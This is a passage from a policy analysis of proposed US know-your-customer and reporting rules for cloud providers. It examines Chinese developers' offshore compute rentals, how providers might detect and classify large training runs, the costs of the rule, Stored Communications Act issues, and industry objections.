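At 40 percent of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. The capacity in the last row could therefore support between one and nine such runs at a time, or fifteen to a hundred runs the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each using 3,000 chips. US-controlled clouds abroad have enough capacity for foreign developers' large runs, but this does not mean that developers use them.

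### Chinese rentals abroad

Poleg grouped the models in Epoch AI's database by country and found that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. Chinese developers therefore matter most for a rule about foreign customers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation combining reported clusters, procurement documents and an allowance for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King's estimate ranges much more widely, from 670,000 to the full 9 million available to rent, but she thinks the lower figure is probably closer.

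Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. ChinaTalk's figures imply a higher share, about 37 percent already. About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is for computing in Southeast Asia.

It is less clear how much of the rented capacity goes into training. ChinaTalk thought network delays between China and foreign data centres would probably prevent large-scale training. This is unconvincing because the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same cluster, and engineers in China only need to send instructions and data and copy the results. Data centre staff told Caijing that many Chinese companies train abroad, where they can get the best chips, and serve users from data centres at home.

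Five cases give some idea of who supplies the chips. The training times in the table are again based on the assumption that each chip runs at 40 percent of its full speed of 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Customer and location | Chips | Owner and operator | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Report under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company | 19 months | No |
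| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | Datasection, a Japanese cloud company | 3 months | No |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 B200s | Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company | 5 weeks | No |
| ByteDance, Johor, Malaysia | Not disclosed | Oracle provides the cloud service; chip owner not disclosed | Unknown | Possibly |
| Moonshot, Thailand | GB300s, number not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | Only if the provider was American |

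The start-up INF Tech trains systems for financial and scientific uses. Its cluster would have fallen outside the proposed rule because of both the cluster's size and its Indonesian owner.

The Japanese cluster that Tencent rented is large enough to pass the threshold of Biden's order in three months, but its operator is not American. Tan stresses that such rentals were legal and that nobody was hiding them. Governments learned of this one from press reports.

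Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani on about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware. According to Particle.news, which also cited the Journal, Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster. Expanding its hardware twenty-five-fold for one customer would make Aolani in some ways more like a purchasing agent than an ordinary cloud provider, but the proposed rule did not treat such companies differently. ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development and to serve customers outside China, so only part of the cluster would be used to train models. The project now depends on US licences.

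In a January 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. ChinaTalk's later estimate treats the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, as its biggest variable. This case matters most for the second premise because an American company would have the customer's account and usage records. Whether the 2024 proposal would have led to a report depends on which Oracle company signed the contract and who owned the chips.

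In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, days after the company released Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan. Kratsios gave no evidence in his post and did not name the Thai operator. His accusation still shows that US officials can sometimes learn of offshore training without a report from a cloud provider, though he made it publicly only after the model was finished.

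Alibaba has also trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asia. TechSpot says Chinese companies commonly lease Nvidia chips from "foreign-owned facilities", which could mean American or local ones.

The first three clusters in the table have about 53,000 chips in total. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, so they equal roughly 133,000 H100s, or 13 percent of its estimate of all Chinese remote access. None of these chips are in a US-controlled cloud. But the sample is small and probably underrepresents US-controlled clouds, because a large American cloud company can add a Chinese customer without placing a conspicuous order for chips, whereas Aolani could not.

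Broader counts suggest that Chinese customers are common in Southeast Asia. The New York Times found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of capacity in the same four countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would rise to 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

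Singapore matters more as a place of business than as a training site. Companies buy chips and sign contracts there, but most of the new capacity is in Malaysia. In Johor, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Caijing.

### Local clouds, specialist providers and purchases

Many governments want computing capacity that foreigners cannot control. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that Nvidia expected $20 billion of revenue in one fiscal year from countries building their own AI infrastructure, and that the research firm IDC expects the market for sovereign clouds to exceed $250 billion in 2027. A rule for US providers will not apply to sovereign clouds operated by local companies.

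American companies also sell sovereign clouds. Amazon is spending €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud, and Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle sell similar products. A Stanford study of the largest American suppliers, summarized by CIO Dive, found that these products meet demand for more local control but deepen customers' reliance on the sellers. American companies will therefore operate some new sovereign capacity and have access to its usage records, unless the customer runs the system itself or the contract blocks that access.

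Specialist chip-rental companies, often called neoclouds, are harder to assess. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers repeatedly asking them for capacity, but could not find out how many of the companies agreed. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, November 2026) reports a similar approach in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot mainly wanted to run finished models, but also asked about training clusters. European neoclouds would have had to report under the 2024 proposal only if they resold an American provider's service.

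Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. In ownership data, those chips belong to the neoclouds, although Microsoft has the customer accounts. As neoclouds grow, the share of chips that American companies own could therefore fall faster than the share for which they have the customer accounts.

A developer that trains only on its own chips has no cloud provider. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports the US government's claim that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is almost two-thirds of the computing capacity that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can reach remotely. Chinese companies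 may also keep chips in their own data centres abroad, and Garcia Herrero mentions ByteDance's sites in Finland.

The new licensing rule will probably change these proportions quickly. Before BIS published it, Chinese companies were already trying to secure more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Afterwards, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), Nvidia told its partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. American cloud companies had committed more than $21 billion to AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan. They may take over space that Chinese tenants leave, and their exemption from the new country-wide licences should help.

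Existing contracts could slow the change. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing capacity for five to seven years, although providers above the chip threshold will need licences to keep serving them.

### The share a reporting duty could cover

Nobody has measured the share of foreign developers' offshore training that takes place in US-controlled clouds, but a simple calculation gives a plausible figure. Suppose Chinese developers do three-quarters of this training and get a quarter of their computing for it from American operators. Suppose other foreign developers get 56 percent from them, the American share of AI investment abroad:

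(0.75 × 0.25) + (0.25 × 0.56) ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent

The 25 percent figure for Chinese developers is the least well supported number in this estimate. The three documented clusters with known owners would imply zero, but the figure allows for the Oracle cluster and for rentals that American companies have not disclosed. Raising it from zero to 50 percent raises the result from 14 to about 52 percent.

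A duty could cover this share if it applied to all American operators, including their foreign subsidiaries, and had a threshold low enough to include the runs. The 2024 proposal would have covered less. If foreign subsidiaries both owned the chips and signed the contracts for half of this business, the central estimate would fall to about 17 percent.

By 2029, Chinese developers may get only a tenth of their offshore computing from American operators, because the largest rentals need licences and local clouds have grown. If other foreign developers got half of theirs from American operators, and each group's share of the combined total stayed the same, a duty could cover about 20 percent of that total.

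The percentage might also hold steady if many Chinese developers moved their training home. If they then accounted for only half of the remaining offshore training, the same assumptions would give 30 percent. This would be less reassuring, because American providers would cover nearly as large a share of offshore training as today but much less of Chinese developers' training.

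## What a provider can see of a customer's training run

Even an American cloud provider that holds the customer's account can report a training run only if it recognises one. Providers do not normally read their customers' code or data, so they must infer what a customer is doing from the contract, the bill and measurements of the machines.

### What the provider already records

Heim and colleagues held six interviews with cloud companies in late 2023 and early 2024, and also read providers' privacy policies. They sorted what a provider can know about a customer into five levels:

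| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by working more slowly |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by working more slowly |
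| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

The information that is hardest to fake, such as the number of chips a customer uses, is also the least detailed. A customer that registers under an invented company name still cannot use 40,000 chips while paying for 4,000.

The provider also knows the network layout, so it knows which machines can exchange data fast enough to work on one model. It meters the data entering and leaving the cluster. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. By contrast, a service for users receives questions and sends answers over the internet all day.

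### The upper bound on operations

The provider gets its upper limit by multiplying chips, seconds of use and peak speed. For 40,000 of the chips in the earlier examples and 90 days:

40,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

At 40 percent of peak speed, the customer performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for one training run above the threshold in Biden's order. But the customer would get the same bill in each of these cases:

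- All 40,000 chips train one model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
- 10,000 chips train a model, using 3.1 × 10^25 operations, while the other 30,000 answer users' questions.
- All 40,000 chips answer users' questions, and there is no training run.

The chips do much the same arithmetic in all three. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, of which two produce the model's output and four calculate how to change the weights. A finished model needs only the first two to answer a question. If the provider also measured how busy each chip was, it could replace the assumed 40 percent with a measured figure, but it would still have only one total for everything the customer did.

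The bound is most useful for ruling customers out, since a customer whose bound is below the threshold cannot have crossed it on that provider's machines. But the provider has to calculate the bound using the chips' fastest number format. For the ten thousand chips in the invented case, the bound is 7.8 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit speed but almost 1.6 × 10^26 at 8-bit speed, so the provider could not rule out a run above 10^26 operations without knowing which format the developer used.

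Providers also need to choose the number of chips at which to start checking. Heim and colleagues suggested that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed to reach 10^26 operations. Those assumptions give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider that started checking at 60,000 would miss some covered runs.

### Telling training from other work

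Unlike serving users, training runs in a regular cycle. The chips process a batch of examples, exchange their results, update the weights and start again, often about once a second. Power use rises while the chips process a batch and falls while they exchange results.

Heim and colleagues cited older research in which a classifier trained on data from over 3,000 jobs distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. In 2026, three teams tested the more relevant task of detecting whether a machine is training a model at all, each measuring from a different distance.

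In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements from chips' built-in sensors, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier used these readings to label 30-second samples as training or something else, and it was correct for 98.2 percent of them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They used the recordings to distinguish training from running finished models and from work unrelated to AI, with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's electricity use. They used simulated power data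 because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

All three teams also tried to hide training from their own detectors. Rahman and Tajdari did this over five rounds, improving the classifier each time. In the hardest round, where the person hiding the training knew how the previous version worked, the improved classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of runs that used an unfamiliar disguise. On machines with several chips, it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training, because traffic between chips is harder to conceal.

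Disguising a training run also takes extra time and computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's methods slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective method Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in 73 percent of five-minute samples, but their detector caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a test on a very small model, that method required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held at large scale, a run of 10^26 operations would grow to 1.9 × 10^26, and the extra chip-hours would appear on the bill.

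False alarms may trouble a provider more than disguised training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, a provider checking 1,000 large non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 30 of them. It could reduce these errors by monitoring jobs for longer and checking the contract, and the 2024 proposal required only awareness of a high probability, but some companies would still have to explain their work. Kimpson and colleagues add that answering a large batch of questions at once can have the same rhythm of activity as training.

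None of the three teams tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one job used 90 percent of the computing power behind the meter. A cloud data centre with many customers would need separate meters for its largest customers. But unlike these researchers, a provider can collect examples from its own clusters and ask the customer what it is doing.

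### The effect of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the signals harder to interpret, because most of the machines may be generating the model's attempts at tasks, usually with the same software developers use to serve finished models. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into generating text, evaluating it and updating the weights, and finds that generation gradually becomes the part that uses the most computing resources.

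The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning jobs configured with up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generating text. If both figures apply to the same job, a perfectly accurate classifier that looked at each chip separately would label only 18 percent of the chips as training.

The upper bound also becomes less informative. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that generating an attempt takes fewer operations than learning from it but more chip time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A provider that multiplies chip-hours by peak speed will therefore overstate the number of operations by more than it would for ordinary training.

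Some clues suggest that the two groups of chips belong together. The training chips have to send new weights to the generating chips frequently. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users' requests arrive unpredictably, whereas in reinforcement learning the developer launches requests in batches and often repeats the same tasks. A provider might observe heavy computation with little outside traffic. But a company using a finished model to process its own documents could produce a similar pattern, and a developer might generate the attempts in one cloud and update the weights in another.

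Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp include reinforcement learning in the kinds of training they list, and Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate it. Their accuracy figures are therefore of little use for judging reinforcement learning, a growing part of how developers build models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for rules. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoids the problem by covering both uses. A reporting duty could do the same, but it would produce more reports on companies that are not training models.

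### Virtual machines, managed services and bare metal

What a provider can measure also depends on the service it has sold. In a managed training service, the customer submits a job to software that the provider operates, so the provider knows that the job is training and how many machines it uses without having to classify the workload.

A virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, the provider's program for dividing up a computer. Heim and colleagues mention the hypervisor as one place where a provider could measure how much work the AI chips are doing. In practice, the provider may give the customer's virtual machine direct control of the chips, which reduces what the provider can measure from the hypervisor.

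On a bare-metal server, the provider has no hypervisor beneath the customer's operating system. It can still record power use and the traffic through its network switches, but readings from inside the machine may have to pass through software the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, and they describe a cloud customer as someone who does not control the underlying operating system. A bare-metal customer does control it, so the provider should rely on measurements taken outside the machine, such as those Gargiulo and Kulp tested. This matters for large runs because a developer that wants the full performance of its chips has good reason to choose bare metal.

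### Confidentiality

Code, training data and model weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Cloud providers promise not to look at them except to keep the service running or comply with the law. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, so some customers would be giving a competitor details of their work. Foreign customers may worry that the US government will also receive those details.

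Measurements that leave out a customer's code and data can still expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people used physical signals from a chip to recover a model's design and weights, and in one case to reconstruct what users had typed. Detailed measurements make it easier to recognise training, but also to learn things the customer wants to hide.

Supporters of monitoring have proposed several ways to limit the intrusion. One is to collect only coarse data. Billing records contain nothing about how a model works, and Rahman and Tajdari got their results from one reading a second, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million a second. Another is to set a threshold, so that a provider examines only the few customers who rent enough chips for a very large run.

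Heim and colleagues also suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, so that the provider needs to investigate only if the usage data do not match the declaration or the classifier is unsure. This works well for reinforcement learning, where the customer can say which chips belong to the same project. A dishonest customer could describe a training run as a service for users, but would have to make its power use and network traffic fit that description for months.

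Confidential computing is the most ambitious proposal. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run code in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot see into. The chip can issue a signed statement about what ran there. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it had used a certain amount of computing or a certain dataset without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought this needed more development. A customer can also use the same protection to keep its provider from seeing what it runs, and a statement about one machine does not cover work the customer did elsewhere.

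These replies are convincing if a provider has to report only the customer's name and the size and dates of the run. They are much weaker if it has to report what the model can do, what data it was trained on or, as in the 2024 proposal, the customer's training practices.

### Runs that no single provider sees

A provider has no records of what its customer does in other clouds, so a developer that moves a half-trained model to a second provider can keep its total at each one below the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also track how fast a customer is computing. The customer with 40,000 chips has performed only 6.2 × 10^25 operations after 45 days, but the provider can notice before the customer leaves that, at this speed, the total would pass 10^26 by day 73.

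If a developer uses several providers at the same time, each provider sees only part of the training run's speed and total computation. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think a provider might detect such a run from the amount of data the cluster exchanges with outside addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless providers share information, and they consider work on customer checks and monitoring to be moving too slowly given the risk. A government that received reports from all the providers could add up the parts, but only if each part was large enough to report and the customer used the same name with every provider.

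Usage data do not show whether a customer is acting for someone else, because a contractor training a model for a hidden client uses the chips exactly as it would for itself. Transferring the trained model to the client can also go unnoticed. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in less than 15 minutes. The provider therefore has to rely on its identity checks, such as checking who pays and where users log in from.

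### Training across distant data centres

Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data over very fast links after every step. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways this is changing: distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines with nobody in charge.

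Large companies already do the first, as Google and OpenAI did for the models mentioned earlier. Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The paper also describes a much larger hypothetical case, in which 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre join 23 sites in the eastern United States with a total power of 10 gigawatts. At full speed, the sites could together perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second. At 30 percent of that speed, a 100-day run would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as were used to train Grok 4. The network connecting them would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would delay the run by five days at most.

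The incentive to build such networks is growing. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on links between regions. A provider that owns all the sites can still detect a run split between them by adding up the customer's chips across them. Splitting the run would defeat only a rule that counts each data centre separately, as the interim test in Biden's order did.

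Newer training methods also work over much slower links. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps, and the sites then combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which sites don't have to wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and the finished models perform about as well as conventionally trained ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That model is small by current standards, and the method is less proven for frontier models than training over dedicated fibre.

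Decentralised training over the internet is further behind. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth as much as the largest conventional runs. They had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous number of chips.

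The more worrying case for a reporting duty is between these two, where one developer rents a few sizeable clusters from different providers. Epoch AI cites results suggesting that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to losing about a third of the computing power. A run that needed 10^26 operations at one site would then need 1.5 × 10^26 across eight, or 1.9 × 10^25 at each, which is about 6,100 chips per provider for 90 days. The developer would have to negotiate eight contracts and keep eight clusters working together, and these sources give no example of anyone training a frontier model across competing providers. Still, it seems feasible for a well-funded developer with a strong reason to hide, and much easier for a run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which needs only about 3,000 chips in total.

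A provider can therefore usually recognise a large run and identify the developer when a company rents from that provider alone and in its own name. If the developer is trying to stay hidden, this is possible only if someone combines the records of several providers. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods do not reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so it is still possible to look for the chips even when no single contract stands out.

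### Reports from the chips themselves

Some researchers propose that the chips themselves keep records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal of this kind, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its work, and inspectors later examine a sample of chips. Dividing a run among more chips does not help the developer avoid detection. A thousand chips working for 100 hours and ten thousand working for 10 hours both use 100,000 chip-hours, so they save the same number of snapshots on average. In the second case the snapshots are spread over more chips, so the inspectors' sample is more likely to include a chip that holds one. The method works equally well however many providers own the chips, whereas a provider's own records are weakest when a run is split among several providers.

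Location checks could also limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server would send the chip a signed message and time the reply. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds, including travel both ways, is at most 200 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network can cause the same delay. Such checks would have supplied the data centre's location, which the 2024 report left out, and could also work for chips in locally owned clouds such as YTL's in Malaysia.

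*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using registries of chips, location checks and customer identification together. Each would provide something the others lack. Officials could use a registry and a location check to learn that 6,000 chips were in a particular data centre and which provider to ask about them, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that neither shows what the chips are doing. A record kept on the chip might show that it was training a model but would not normally name the customer, whose identity the provider knows.

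Chip-based reporting cannot yet replace what the provider itself can observe. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their method needs when the operator of the machines is hiding something: sensor readings that nobody can alter, a secure way to send them, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Those protections depend on the chip's hardware and firmware, so a government would need the cooperation of Nvidia and the other chip designers, and it might not be possible to add them to chips already in use.

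## Costs, the use made of reports, and the loss of customers

The case for reporting also depends on foreign developers not leaving American clouds to avoid it, and on officials acting on what they learn. Nobody has tested either assumption directly, because the 2024 proposal never took effect. The available evidence comes from BIS's estimates, the comments on the proposal and the long experience of banks.

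### What BIS expected the rule to cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. Its low estimate covers about 25 core providers, and its high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them probably did not resell cloud computing.

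| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the identification program | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Handling reports from resellers and on training runs | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total, including smaller items | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

Reports account for less than a tenth of either total, and part of that is resellers' paperwork. Most of the expense comes from the identity checks, which would have applied to every foreign account, however small.

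The department assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take a manager 20 minutes and cost about $39. It could not put a value on the benefits.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought these numbers were far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to complete it. At those prices, the 1.8 million checks in BIS's high estimate would cost between $920 million and $8.3 billion. BIS also expected a manager to design an identification program in two weeks, but one coalition member estimated that a small provider would need a year of engineering work and perhaps $1 million or more. The coalition added that the census category closest to BIS's definition of a provider contains over 17,000 companies.

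The bank figures probably overstate the cost for most cloud customers. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Banks also have to understand a client's business and expected transactions, which BIS did not ask of cloud providers. But 20 minutes is implausibly short for tracing a foreign company's owners through several holding companies.

The dispute hardly matters for very large training runs. BIS put the time for a training report at 20 minutes too, which is optimistic because the provider would have to ask the customer about its security incidents and training practices. But even if the report took 200 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $30,000, less than 0.01 percent of the $350 million that Heim and Egan estimated for a run of 10^26 operations.

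Supporters such as Egan and Heim also reply that the duty would affect very few companies. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, thought officials could defend the rules as initially applying to only "a handful of foreign companies". The argument is convincing for training reports with a high threshold, but not for the rest of the 2024 proposal, under which a student renting one server would have gone through the same identity check as a frontier developer. It is also weaker if officials lower the threshold enough to cover the models that Chinese companies actually train.

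### Objections from industry and privacy groups

BIS received 522 comments on the proposed rule, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The 2021 advance notice drew 21 comments.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition submitted one of the most hostile comments. It found "zero substantial evidence" that the rule would improve national security, and told the department not to require everyone "in effect to get a license to use the Internet". The large cloud companies were more measured. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, quotes Microsoft's request to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Microsoft had called for customer checks on AI developers a year earlier, and its request only partly departs from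 that position. The software association BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, wrote that such checks could play an important role if they concentrated on the most capable models, and suggested the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order.

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, signed a joint letter with ten other groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and industry bodies from Japan and Germany. The groups feared that the AI reports "will undermine trust in U.S. IaaS providers". They asked the department to handle the reports in a separate rule and to consider limiting them to countries of concern. That limit would leave officials with no information about developers in France or Saudi Arabia, and the reports would largely cover the same Chinese customers who now need licences.

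Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, of the research centre CSET, took almost the opposite view from BSA. They wanted BIS to go ahead with the identity checks, which they considered an important first step against hackers, but to postpone the training reports until allies had similar rules (Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2024).

Privacy groups worried about the data that providers would have to store. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that promotes privacy and free expression online, warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that governments would demand the data and hackers would try to steal it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, expected many providers to keep copies of the documents Americans used to prove their nationality, in case of an audit. It wanted providers to destroy them promptly.

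The group also said that keeping every foreign customer's records for two years after the account closed was disproportionate. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days, but even two years is a short time to keep records on AI training. BIS could have met both concerns by setting a short period for ordinary accounts and a much longer one for the few customers above a computing threshold.

### The Stored Communications Act

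The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, may forbid the training reports. Under the Act, a company that offers storage or processing to the public may not give customer records to a government agency without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that most of the providers covered by the proposal would fit this description. Commerce would need at least a subpoena to get a customer's name, address and means of payment, and perhaps a court order to get IP addresses. BSA added that some details of a training run might count as the content of communications, for which the government needs a warrant.

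BIS relied on emergency powers, but the Act's emergency exception requires an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the general wording of the emergency powers statute cannot override a specific prohibition. The argument seems strong, and BIS did not explain in the proposal how the reports would comply with the Act.

The Act also permits disclosure with the customer's consent. The Center for Democracy & Technology did not think this exception applied. A provider could still write consent into its contracts for very large clusters, but a court would then have to decide whether consent counts when the customer cannot rent the chips without giving it.

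BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own runs to the US government and that the provider only check that they had done so. The provider could withhold access to its chips until it saw proof, which would make the duty partly enforceable abroad. But Commerce would then receive the customer's account of the run, and if the provider noticed that its bill did not match that account, the Act might prevent it from telling anyone. Officials would lose much of the independent check that made cloud providers attractive as a source.

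Congress could settle the matter with a new exception, as it has already done for banks. The law that protects bank customers' records from the government does not apply to reports that another federal law requires.

### Whether customers would leave

Many commenters expected to lose customers to foreign competitors. Amazon's cloud division warned of "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). ITIF, a think tank, said the rule could create "the appearance, if not the reality" of government interference with foreign users (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). Amazon has an interest in this argument, but Feldgoise and Dohmen, who do not sell cloud services, also thought reporting could push developers towards providers outside the United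 States. None of them estimated how many customers would leave.

Most small foreign clouds are not an alternative to US providers for a frontier developer, which needs thousands of advanced chips on one fast network. Allison and Triolo estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the world market for infrastructure as a service in 2024. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were competing with them in some markets, notably in the Global South, but Chinese companies have trouble getting enough advanced chips for themselves.

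The more realistic alternatives are local clouds and specialist chip-rental companies, such as Tencent's provider in Japan, which buy the same Nvidia chips as the large American cloud providers. These companies may have to build a cluster to order if a developer needs a large one, so a developer could use them for a project planned well ahead but would find it hard to switch to them in the middle of a training run.

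A developer is unlikely to change cloud providers to avoid the cost of a report, which would be far less than the $3.5 million at stake in a 1 percent price difference on a $350 million training run. It might switch, however, to keep its plans from the US government, particularly if the report must describe its training practices and past security failures. BIS could reduce this incentive by asking only for the developer's name and the size and dates of the run.

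The November 2026 licensing rule applies to operators of any nationality that use the controlled chips, so a large Chinese customer cannot avoid it by moving from an American cloud in Malaysia to a Malaysian one. A French developer does not need a licence whether its cloud provider is American or not, so it could still avoid a revived reporting duty by renting from a European company.

Allison and Triolo described unease in Europe and Asia about dependence on American clouds. They cited a group of French experts who told President Macron in 2024 that the American plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" in AI. Allison and Triolo suspected that the experts' view partly reflected the influence of Mistral, a French AI company. They also noted that the plans had received much less attention in Europe and Tokyo than the CLOUD Act or the chip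 controls. Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, feared that the rule would help European governments that already favoured local providers.

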